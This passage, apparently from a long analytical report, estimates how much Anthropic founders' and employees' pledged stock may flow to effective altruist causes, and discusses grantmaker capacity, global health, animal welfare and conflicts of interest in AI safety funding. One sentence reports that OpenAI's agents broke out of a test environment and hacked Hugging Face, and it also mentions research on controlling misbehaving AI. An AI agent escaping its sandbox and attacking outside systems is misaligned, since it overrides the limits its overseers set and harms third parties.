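| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledged shares | $112 billion | $112 billion |
| Fraction the founders give away | 25% | 90% |
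| Fraction of those gifts to effective altruist causes | 20% | 50% |
| From the founders | $5.6 billion | $50.4 billion |
| Employees' pledged shares and the match | $66.4 billion | $66.4 billion |
| Fraction the employees give away | 100% | 100% |
| Fraction of those gifts to effective altruist causes | 30% | 70% |
| From the employees and the match | $19.9 billion | $46.5 billion |
| Total | $25.5 billion | $96.9 billion |

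For the founders, the low figure of 25% allows for the poor record of the Giving Pledge's early signers, and the high figure of 90% assumes that nearly all the founders keep their word. Because the seven founders have similar stakes, the low case requires between one and two of them to give only to effective altruist causes, and the high case requires three or four.

The employees' fraction is 100% because their pledges appear to be binding. That is slightly high, since some employees may leave before their stock vests.

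Both cases also omit some likely gifts. Employees may give away shares they haven't pledged, and early investors with ties to the movement may donate theirs. If those investors own 1% of Anthropic and donate the whole stake to effective altruist causes, they would add $15 billion at the offer price. The adviser's guess implies that AI safety philanthropists own about 3.3%, but no filing confirms that figure.

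### The same cases at other prices and over ten years

Every total rises and falls in proportion to the share price. The next table repeats the two cases at half the offer price and at the 3 December close, and divides each total evenly over ten years.

| Share price | Low case: total | Low case: per year | High case: total | High case: per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $41.50 | $12.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $48.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
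| $83 | $25.5 billion | $2.6 billion | $96.9 billion | $9.7 billion |
| About $121 | $37.2 billion | $3.7 billion | $141.2 billion | $14.1 billion |

The movement's current funding is hard to estimate because grantmakers fund one another and people disagree about what counts. The same adviser expected philanthropists to give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026. Ransohoff puts GiveWell at about $500 million a year, and a commenter on *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post about how charities should approach Anthropic's staff, puts farmed animal welfare at $250 million. These figures add up to roughly $2.4 billion, but they leave out smaller causes, and others put AI safety funding much lower.

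At the offer price, the low case would roughly double the movement's annual funding, and the high case would multiply it by five. Even at half the offer price, the low case would increase funding by about 50%, a large change for charities that have relied on a few donors.

Splitting the money evenly over ten years is a simplification. Giving will start slowly because of the lock-ups, and donors who expect AI to transform the world soon may then give away much more than a tenth of their money each year.

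Bettors were much more pessimistic before the listing. Manifold's *How much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?*, a small play-money prediction market, counts gifts to all causes by the end of 2030. Its prices implied a 29% chance of more than $10 billion and a 13% chance of more than $30 billion, with a median between $3 billion and $10 billion.

Even the low case implies more than that. In it, the founders and employees give $94 billion to all causes over ten years. If grants began in mid-2027 and continued at a steady rate, they would total about $33 billion by the end of 2030. The bettors had to allow for the possibility that Anthropic would never list, so their odds should be higher now. But they also thought it quite likely that rich people would give slowly, and the Giving Pledge's record supports that view. The low case is cautious, but the real total could still be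 lower.

### What Anthropic's staff want to fund

There is no known public survey of which causes Anthropic's employees plan to support. The available evidence consists of social ties, a few small gifts and the accounts of people who advise donors or hope to receive their money.

The best count of social ties between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, but only around 1% of Anthropic's staff. Three of those who registered were recruiters, who may have gone to find job candidates.

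Effective altruists probably account for a larger share of the stock that employees have pledged than of the workforce. Early staff seem to have pledged about two-thirds of that stock, and effective altruists are likely to be more common among them, though this is unproven.

Transformer also reports that Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, a prominent employee, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Counting Dario Amodei, two of the seven founders have signed. But a pledge of a tenth of their income is much less than a commitment to give their $32 billion of promised stock to effective charities. Benjamin Mann, who isn't one of the seven, published a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist.

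Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of the company's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to nonprofits that might review its safety work. Karnofsky knows both the staff and the movement well, so his comment is a useful hint that AI safety will get a large part of the money, though he gave no percentage.

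Political gifts also show that some Anthropic employees care enough about AI policy to spend their own money on it. According to Transformer, employees had given $401,250 by March to the campaigns of four candidates, among them Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters call champions of AI safety. The sum is tiny compared with the pledged stock, and political gifts can't earn the company match. Employees may still give some of their unpledged shares to politics instead of charity.

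Donor advisers describe a broader mix of causes. One adviser says that people at leading AI companies have begun to send large global health gifts through advisers. The adviser is working on an allocation of at least $10 million over several years. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard of contact with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Erin Woo reports in The Information that philanthropies hoping for a windfall have been talking to AI company staff, and that wild animals could benefit.

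These accounts are useful but biased. A global health adviser mostly meets people who want to fund global health, and a charity director has an incentive to sound hopeful. The accounts also cover few people and little money. Shorb mentioned only a couple of employees, and even a $100 million allocation would be less than 0.2% of the employees' pledges and match.

Many employees may not choose individual charities. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, whose author works at Senterra Funders, reports that most of the employees the author has spoken to would rather find a fund manager they trust than compare charities. They work long hours, and some found direct pitches stressful. If this is typical, where much of the money goes will depend on which advisers employees choose. Employees who trust Coefficient Giving or GiveWell would send nearly all of their donations to effective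 altruist causes, while a conventional wealth manager might guide others towards universities and hospitals.

Two outlets expect new AI donors to give through the movement's own advisers. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and says it and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to be the two main vehicles for the new money. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that AI multimillionaires will turn to Coefficient Giving and to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Neither prediction is based on data about what employees have decided.

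Berger gave a more modest estimate at the July event, where he expected donors to defer to organisations like Coefficient Giving for "well under 50 percent" of the new money. This still leaves room for the high case, because he was talking about the whole pool, and noted that about half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which won't defer to Coefficient Giving. If donors deferred on 25% of the pool, all of it from the Anthropic half, they would be deferring on about 50% of the Anthropic money. Donors can also fund effective altruist causes without Coefficient Giving's help.

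On this evidence, 30% is a reasonable low assumption for the employees, and 70% is possible only if the early staff are as committed as their admirers believe. The evidence on the founders is weaker. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) describes their pledge as a response to inequality.

### Which assumptions matter most

One way to compare the inputs is to set each fraction to the middle of its range and then change one input at a time. At $83, the middle values give about $56 billion.

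| Input | Range | Resulting total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share price | $41.50 to about $121 | $28 billion to $81 billion |
| Fraction of the employees' money going to effective altruist causes | 30% to 70% | $42 billion to $69 billion |
| Fraction of their pledge that the founders give away | 25% to 90% | $43 billion to $68 billion |
| Fraction of the founders' gifts going to effective altruist causes | 20% to 50% | $46 billion to $65 billion |

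The share price affects the total most. Among the fractions, the employees' choice of causes matters about as much as whether the founders keep their pledge. The founders still add more uncertainty than the employees, because nobody knows how much they will give or to which causes. Changing both of the founders' fractions together moves the total from $39 billion to $84 billion.

More elaborate models can't remove these uncertainties. In *Live models & dashboards of anticipated ~AI-wealth going to ~EA*, Reinstein (2026) offers a calculator, lets readers add their own estimates, and says that AI produced most of the content. Such tools make it easy to see how the answer changes with the assumptions, but someone still has to supply the fractions, and so far those have been guesses.

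### Whether "tens of billions" holds up

If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, five of the six totals in the price table are large enough, and only the low case at half the offer price is not. The August claim is therefore a reasonable estimate of what effective altruist causes might receive over about a decade, though the two outlets gave little evidence for it.

It would be wrong as an annual figure, because none of the cases reaches $20 billion a year and only the high case at the December price exceeds $10 billion.

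The claim depends more on the employees than on the founders. If the founders gave only the low case's $5.6 billion, employees would need to send about 22% of their pledges and match to effective altruist causes for the total to reach $20 billion at the offer price. Under the adviser's guess, about that much would go to AI safety alone, so gifts to global health and animal welfare would take the total past $20 billion. If the founders gave nothing, employees would need to send about 30% to reach $20 billion.

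The fraction of their money that employees would have to give to these causes rises quickly as the share price falls. At $41.50, with the founders' fractions still at their low values, it would be about 52%. Some early staff will probably give that much, but there isn't enough evidence to assume that the whole group would.

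## Grantmakers, causes and the limits on spending well

Effective altruism's two largest grantmakers, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, expect to give away $2 billion to $3 billion in 2026. Anthropic's founders and employees would add about $2.6 billion a year to that in the low case and $9.7 billion in the high case. Global health could probably absorb several billion dollars more a year, with returns falling slowly. The animal welfare field is so small that a few per cent of the new money would transform it. Both fields may have too few people to choose grants and run programmes well.

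### How a donation becomes a grant

An employee with $10 million in a donor-advised fund can choose charities alone, consult an adviser or let a grantmaker decide. An adviser learns what the donor cares about and proposes grants, which the donor can accept or reject. Longview Philanthropy advises donors this way and also runs pooled funds, which combine many people's donations and let professional managers pick the recipients.

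GiveWell also runs pooled funds. Its Top Charities Fund supports four programmes with unusually strong evidence and commits each donation within six months. Its All Grants Fund can pay for newer and riskier work as well. Donors put $126 million into the Top Charities Fund and $154 million into the All Grants Fund in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

Before GiveWell makes a grant, its researchers estimate how many people the programme would help, what it would cost and whether another funder would pay for it anyway. GiveWell (2026) reports that in 2025 they opened more than 200 formal investigations and approved 131 grants to 69 organisations, work that took tens of thousands of hours.

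Many charities try to skip this process by approaching donors directly. Some employees of leading AI companies receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers, according to an adviser who works with them. The employees suspect that senders collect their work addresses from the web or guess them. When someone in one group chat asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic staff, every member replied with their own charity, fund or project, many of which did not fit the request.

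The adviser tells charities that cold emails almost never work and that they should earn the approval of evaluators whom the staff already trust. The adviser runs a fund and an advisory firm, so the advice is self-interested, but it is probably right. Someone who can't read a thousand pitches a year will ignore most and rely on a few sources they trust. The pitches may therefore increase the influence of the largest grantmakers.

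### How the grantmakers have prepared

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Semafor reported in September that the organization was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026. Asked how large it might become, Berger said the organization had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

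Coefficient Giving took its biggest step on 23 July, when it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge. It says this is mainly because Good Ventures and other donors will probably have much more to give in future, though that depends on "some extremely volatile assets". It does not name the assets, but shares in AI companies fit the description.

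In February, GiveWell planned to grant $500 million or more in 2026. By July it had committed over $400 million and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Its research team grew from 38 people to 85 in about two years (GiveWell, 2026). GiveWell's total overlaps with Coefficient Giving's, because GiveWell recommends the grants that Coefficient Giving's $1 billion pays for.

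If GiveWell granted $1 billion a year, each of its researchers would be responsible for about $12 million in grants. At that rate, the low case for Anthropic money would require about 220 more researchers and the high case about 820. Other grantmakers work with far fewer people. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three investigators for technical AI safety, who evaluated more than $140 million in grants that year. Longview had six grantmakers working on AI. One Coefficient Giving employee thought only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants.

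The same employee said that the technical safety team had tripled in size and its grants had risen from $40 million to $140 million, while the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. The employee was judging their own organisation's work, but if they are right, a shortage of staff had been holding back good grants.

People also disagree about how fast GiveWell can spend. It raised $616 million in 2025 and directed $427 million. If its other donors give as much in 2026 as in 2025, it could receive about $1.5 billion, including Coefficient Giving's money, and grant only $1 billion of it. Lewars made a similar point in the comments on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), a post by the chief executive of Fortify Health, a charity that adds iron to wheat flour in India. Lewars would bet that GiveWell receives more than it grants this year, as it has in most years since 2021.

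A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people had made this mistake before, when many assumed that GiveWell could grant no more than $500 million to $600 million in 2026. GiveWell roughly doubled its plans once it expected more money. It also prefers to start each year with enough money for that year's grants, so some of the surplus is deliberate.

Still, GiveWell's past forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2021 it expected to identify $1.5 billion of good opportunities in 2025 and to have $960 million to spend on them. It directed $427 million, less than half of what it had expected to have, partly because it raised less than it had hoped.

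Coefficient Giving is also trying to create more grantmakers. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites proposals for "Launchpad Funds", each run by one manager accountable for solving a particular problem. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea, and $10 million to $50 million or more to a fund that is ready to operate. Applicants have a better chance if their fund could eventually spend $100 million or more from other donors.

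### How the cost of saving a life rises

Room for more funding is the amount a charity or field can still spend before the good done per dollar falls sharply. GiveWell measures it by adding up the funding needs of the opportunities that meet a minimum standard, or bar. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of two malaria programmes that each need $5 million and are eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers, plus a cash transfer programme that needs $20 million. There is room for $10 million if the bar is eight times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers, and $30 million if the bar is lowered to that of cash transfers themselves.

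GiveWell (2021) uses bed nets in Nigeria to show how saving a life can become more expensive as a budget grows. In its example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million in the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million would buy nets for areas with less malaria and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. Tripling the budget would therefore save only 2.25 times as many lives, at an average of about $6,700 each. Someone deciding whether to donate after the first million should use the $8,000 figure, because that is what saving each additional life would cost.

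Costs vary even more in practice than in this hypothetical example. GiveWell estimates that saving a life with vitamin A supplements costs between $1,000 and $8,500 in the programmes it supports.

GiveWell (2026) compares programmes by rating them as multiples of a benchmark. The benchmark is the good that cash does for very poor people by letting them buy more, leaving out any effects on health or the wider economy. In early 2026 GiveWell lowered its funding bar from eight times the benchmark to six.

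A recent grant helps translate these multiples into dollars. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, including $64 million from GiveWell, to provide about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (Lewars, 2026) puts this at roughly 16 times the benchmark. A programme rated half as highly should cost about twice as much per death averted.

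| Multiple of GiveWell's benchmark | What it describes | Rough cost per death averted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | The Congo grant, and the average GiveWell grant in 2025 | $4,100 |
| 8 | GiveWell's bar in 2025 | $8,200 |
| 6 | GiveWell's bar since early 2026 | $11,000 |

The conversion is approximate because the multiples also count benefits such as higher incomes. It shows that the most GiveWell will pay to avert a death has risen by about a third since last year.

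Most of GiveWell's grants are still much better than the minimum. It estimates that the lower bar may add about $90 million in grants this year, less than a sixth of its expected growth. The rest of the growth comes from having more researchers, more experience and larger grants. The Congo grant is GiveWell's largest ever, yet it costs less per life saved than the foundation's 2022 to 2024 average of $5,500, reported in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025). Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for their next net campaigns.

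Lewars therefore objects to calling a charity "full". A large grant uses up opportunities at one level of cost-effectiveness, and the next project may be somewhat worse but still good. If the foundation's next project were 12 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, it would still be twice as good as GiveWell requires.

GiveWell's giving will grow about 2.3-fold from 2025 to 2026, and its bar has fallen by a quarter. If both changes repeated twice more at the same rates, GiveWell would direct about $5.5 billion a year with a bar of 3.4. One year's change is weak evidence for this projection, and the bar would probably fall faster if GiveWell could not keep hiring at its recent pace. But GiveWell now rates simple cash transfers at about 3.4, and those could take far more money.

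### Cash transfers and the gap left by US aid cuts

GiveDirectly sends money to poor households, which can spend it however they like. GiveWell used to base its benchmark on GiveDirectly's main programme. After reviewing new research, it now rates that programme at three to four times the benchmark.

Malaria nets do the most good in places with a lot of malaria, but cash is useful to almost anyone who is very poor. More than 500 million people were living on less than $1.90 a day when GiveWell cited the figure in 2021. Giving each of them $500 once would take $250 billion in transfers and cost donors about $300 billion, if 83 cents of each dollar reached recipients, as GiveWell estimated at the time. So much cash could push up prices, but prices barely rose in a large experiment in rural Kenya, where the transfers equalled about 15% of the local economy.

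Sending that much money is still a practical problem. GiveDirectly has spent months looking for the main barriers to rapid growth, its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told Pollard. One barrier is that recipients need a phone to receive a digital payment. GiveDirectly offers phones for about $15 and usually subtracts the cost from the first transfer. This year it secured investment to build a supply chain for many more. With $1 billion, transfers of $1,000 would reach about 830,000 households. Even if only a quarter of those households lacked a phone, GiveDirectly would need more than 200,000 phones.

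Cuts to US foreign aid have left much larger gaps. The United States spent roughly $12 billion a year on global health before it began cutting aid in early 2025. That year, GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million, mostly for malaria, to meet urgent needs the cuts had created. It granted about $50 million more in the first half of 2026. GiveWell looks for the gaps that are most cost-effective to fill and does not try to replace lost aid in general.

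Gavi, an established organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, could use nearly $3 billion more. It sought at least $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion. Its chief executive has said that every $1.5 billion it lacks puts 1.1 million lives at risk, which works out at about $1,400 per life. That figure comes from someone raising money, and the true cost of saving additional lives is probably higher. Even at several times that cost, filling the gap would meet GiveWell's current bar for cost-effectiveness, though GiveWell has not funded Gavi.

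### What fast growth could do to health charities

The chief executive of Fortify Health, who wrote the post Lewars commented on, welcomes the $1 billion but worries that grantmakers under pressure to spend quickly will be tempted to make larger grants to big international charities. Those charities already have the lawyers, accountants and local offices to handle such grants. They can then offer higher salaries and draw staff away from small organisations that might have developed the next cheap way to save lives. Fortify Health has a stake in this argument, since it is a small organisation and Coefficient Giving lists a $10.2 million grant to it among its recent GiveWell-recommended grants.

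Monitoring could also suffer. Blood tests can take up to a year to show whether iron-fortified flour is reducing anaemia. A funder that wants to move money every few months may not wait for the results, or may avoid programmes that take so long to check. The post cites the example of Dispensers for Safe Water, a water treatment programme whose results in the field differed from what the model had predicted.

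The adviser who reported the cold emails sees similar weaknesses inside charities. Many expect their founders to manage staff, raise money and run programmes at once, and hire too few people for finance, personnel and monitoring. Lean staffing makes a small charity look efficient but leaves it poorly equipped to use the money when a donor offers to triple its budget.

### Animal welfare

Farmed animal welfare receives about $250 million a year, according to the estimate used earlier to calculate the movement's funding. That is less than a cent for each of the tens of billions of land animals farmers raise each year, before counting fish or shrimp. One per cent of Anthropic employees' pledges and match, valued at the offer price, would be about $660 million, more than two and a half years of the field's current funding. If a tenth of the low case went to animals, the field's annual funding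 would double.

Smaller causes could change even more. Wild Animal Initiative, the research funder, has an annual budget in the single-digit millions. An Anthropic employee with an average-sized pledge could direct about $25 million, including the match, enough to fund the whole organisation for several years. Shorb, its director, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Animal groups learned this partly when Good Ventures withdrew in 2024 from work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Shorb expects midsize donors to have an outsized role.

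Shrimp welfare work is easier to expand than research on wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives processors machines that electrically stun shrimp before slaughter, so the shrimp do not die slowly in air or ice. More money can buy more machines, as long as processors agree to use them. Research on wild animals needs trained scientists, and the field is new and has few of them. Coefficient Giving has similarly found in its own work that programmes that deliver health services directly grow more easily than advocacy or scientific research.

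Berger defended such unusual causes to Semafor, arguing that philanthropy should support work that has a strong ethical argument but that voters and markets are unlikely to fund. Donors who agree have no equivalent of GiveWell's bar for deciding when to stop giving, so the first large donors could shape the field around their own judgement.

### Giving now or waiting

Coefficient Giving argues that donors with cash should spend it before the new AI money arrives. If billions of dollars reach global health in 2028, the best programmes will already have funding and each extra dollar will do less good than it would now. Early grants also give charities time to hire people and expand into new regions. Like Reich, it sees the prospect of AI-driven abundance as a reason to spend sooner, because poor countries may then need less help with malaria.

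The case for waiting is that better opportunities may turn up. GiveWell held over about $110 million in 2021 because it expected to find stronger programmes within a few years. It calculated that even if giving opportunities lost 10% of their value every year, one rated five times as cost-effective as cash transfers would take more than 15 years to fall to the level of cash transfers.

The same arithmetic helps to decide whether to wait a year. Suppose a donor can fund a programme at 6 times the benchmark today, or wait a year for research that finds one at 8 times. If the delay loses 10% of the value, waiting yields 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, which beats 6. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the yearly loss exceeds 25%, since 8 × 0.75 = 6. Waiting can therefore make sense for a donor who expects slower change, but not for one who sees a one-in-three chance that AI will make the gift pointless within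 a year.

This reasoning supports waiting only if somebody uses the year to find better grants. Money that sits in a donor-advised fund because its owner is too busy to choose earns only investment returns. A donor who expects dramatic change from AI very soon may not want to fund malaria nets at all. One forum poster called the GiveWell commitment a mistake for a similar reason, arguing that work on AI, pandemics or American democracy would achieve more over ten years.

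GiveWell's 2021 surplus became a large funding gap within a year (GiveWell, 2022). Falling stock and cryptocurrency prices had reduced the donations it expected, while its researchers had roughly doubled the number of good opportunities they had found.

Coefficient Giving accepts that the same could happen again, and thinks future funding is as likely to be far above its forecast as it is to be low or zero. It would rather act now and correct course later. Correcting course is easier for a foundation with billions of dollars than for a small charity that has hired 30 people and signed a lease. Lewars adds in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) that both of the movement's largest grantmakers now depend on the same volatile source of money.

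Money given now can also take time to help people. The Congo grant is already committed, but the nets will go out between 2027 and 2029. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift* describes an even slower gift, in which Coefficient Giving will donate any shares it receives from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. The foundation warns that the shares will produce no cash for some time and that it still needs donations today.

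Coefficient Giving has the stronger argument where programmes are ready but short of money, as in the Congo. Its argument is weaker where too few people can judge or run projects. In those fields, the best early grants would pay for recruitment, training and monitoring. Kumar Garg's warning that philanthropic capital is hard to deploy applies most there, because a capable manager may take years to train, even if donors can sell their shares in a day.

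### A protest against careless spending

In May 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, attacked what its author saw as a cavalier attitude to the coming money. The author wrote that people were pitching half-formed ideas for six- and seven-figure grants while children were dying for lack of bed nets, and proposed funding a project only if it could come close to saving a life, or doing equivalent good, for $10,000. At that price, Ransohoff's $370 billion would save 37 million lives. The author asked the big funders to make sure their donations did as much good as saving at least 30 million.

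The first version of the essay was angrier, and in it the author hoped the big funders were not sleeping at night. One reader replied that such hostility towards people trying to help would drive them away if it became normal. The reader hoped the funders were sleeping well, since constant terror is a poor state of mind for important decisions. The author apologised, rewrote the essay and said the real target was a Silicon Valley culture of treating money as a game.

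The replies dealt mostly with the essay's tone, but its arithmetic has problems too. The $10,000 figure comes from converting the wellbeing that people gain from cash transfers into an equivalent number of lives, not from counting deaths averted. If donors spent $37 billion a year saving lives directly at $10,000 each, they would have to prevent 3.7 million deaths annually. About 4.3 million children under five die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and the cost of saving each life would rise steeply long before donors had prevented most of those deaths.

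A cost of $10,000 per life saved is a reasonable minimum standard for global health. It is close to the $11,000 implied by GiveWell's current bar, and GiveWell expects to find about $1 billion of grants this year that meet that bar, most of them comfortably. The standard is much less useful for AI safety or animal welfare, where nobody can show whether a project meets it. Donors in those fields can still consider what else their money could have done. At GiveWell's bar, $1 million spent on a weak project could have saved about 90 lives.

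## AI safety groups paid from AI company shares

The main funders of nonprofit AI safety work expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the $566 million they gave in 2025. More than three-quarters of that will come from funders who own part of OpenAI or who invested in Anthropic in 2021, either directly or through their main backers. These funders support some groups that test or criticise the two companies. Gifts of stock from Anthropic's employees would make such groups depend even more on the company's share price.

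### Who pays for AI safety work

The funding figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory that Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, keeps up to date. The last column draws partly on the investor list Anthropic published when it announced its first funding round in 2021.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI company shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
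| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz, its main donor with Tuna, invested in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns OpenAI stock |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises many donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic under an earlier name |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Refuses money from AI companies and their staff |
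| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn and Moskovitz pay for its grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Has several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, its co-founder, invested in Anthropic |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Varies |
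| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The total counts some money twice, because these funders also give to one another. Two of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If both funders are left out of both years, the 2026 total is $1.4 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 total.

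Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026. Its own, narrower count covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). On that count, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

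If the donation adviser's guess is right, Anthropic's employees could add about $1.4 billion a year in donations for ten years, with their shares valued at the offer price. That is three-quarters of what the field's main funders expect to give in 2026.

### What more money can buy

Much of the new money pays for researchers and computing power. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient Giving also encourages existing grantees to budget for more computing power, which they need to run experiments on large models, and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies.

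Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year, $68 million grant. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that grant.

Policy work needs less computing power but is harder for foundations to support. US private foundations generally cannot earmark grants for lobbying, so groups that lobby for a law depend more on individual donors, who get no tax deduction for these gifts.

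Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, part of the wider shortage of grantmakers. It has tried to get around this by shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation.

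Money still limits small projects. One new programme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications, according to Manifund. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33, at about $30,000 each. Large projects are limited more by a shortage of experienced people to lead them. The listing may help, because an Anthropic researcher who has become rich can afford to leave and start a nonprofit.

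### How the share price can affect a watchdog

An AI company's share price can affect a group that monitors the company through a chain of ordinary decisions:

1. An employee gives Anthropic stock to a donor-advised fund, and the company adds its match.
2. The fund sells some shares and keeps the rest, so its balance still partly follows the share price.
3. The employee recommends a grant to a group that tests AI models or campaigns for stricter laws.
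4. The group publishes a damaging finding about Anthropic, or persuades a legislature to restrict its products.
5. The share price falls or the donor takes offence, and the next grant is smaller.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this funding back to when effective altruists identified AI safety as a top cause. That drew sympathetic people into AI companies and made some of them rich. Their donations now support the organisations that oversee those companies, which is a problem even if nobody planned it.

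An evaluator has much more to fear from offending its donors than from lowering the share price. Suppose a group spends $20 million a year, $5 million of which comes from gifts of Anthropic stock. If its report lowers the share price by 10%, those gifts shrink by $500,000. If the report offends the donors and they all stop giving, the group loses the full $5 million.

A grantmaker that holds the shares itself is far more exposed to changes in their price. The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit in 2025 was worth $500 million, according to Longterm Wiki's online reference page *Dustin Moskovitz*. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a September social media post that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

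Neither figure is confirmed. Bass may have scaled up the $500 million to match the rise in Anthropic's valuation, which was about 16-fold between early 2025 and June 2026, but that would ignore dilution and any sales. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, based on tax filings, shows assets of $7.94 billion in 2024. If those assets have kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be about half of the portfolio. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the foundation $770 million, more than the field's main funders gave in 2025.

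TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) concludes that scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It warns that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for audits just when they were most needed. That would be true if a serious accident caused the fall, but audits might be less needed if shares fell because AI progress had stalled.

### Donor pressure, self-censorship, jobs and shares

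Donor pressure means that a funder asks for a change or threatens to stop paying. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer reports the accusation but gives no evidence that this was the reason. Its long March article on these conflicts describes no case in which a donor got an evaluator to change a finding about Anthropic.

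Funders in this field sometimes withdraw money over what people say. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a recommended grant to a researcher because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, pay for the fund's grants. Other grantees will have noticed the cancellation, but the fund did not say that the statements concerned Anthropic, so this is not an example of protecting the company.

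Self-censorship is harder to detect because it leaves no record. A researcher can choose a less awkward topic or soften a sentence without being asked. Bias can also make researchers too harsh on a funder's competitor. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood had a conflict of interest, because its largest known backer is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have a stake in OpenAI's biggest rival. OpenAI chose the investigators itself, and there is no sign that they were unfair.

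Jobs create ties even without donations. Someone who evaluates Anthropic may hope to work there or have friends who already do. Karnofsky and several others have moved from the movement's largest grantmaker to the company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, announced the same move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and readers debated whether he should accept company stock. One argued that Carlsmith's future influence made it especially important to avoid a conflict of interest. Another pointed out that a warning about danger may be more credible from someone who would lose money by giving it.

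The most direct conflict of interest arises when a funder owns shares in a company that its grants could affect. Coefficient Giving is partly addressing this by donating the shares from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of its finances. But that arrangement applies to companies that Coefficient Giving chooses to back, while the Anthropic stake comes from Moskovitz's investment in 2021.

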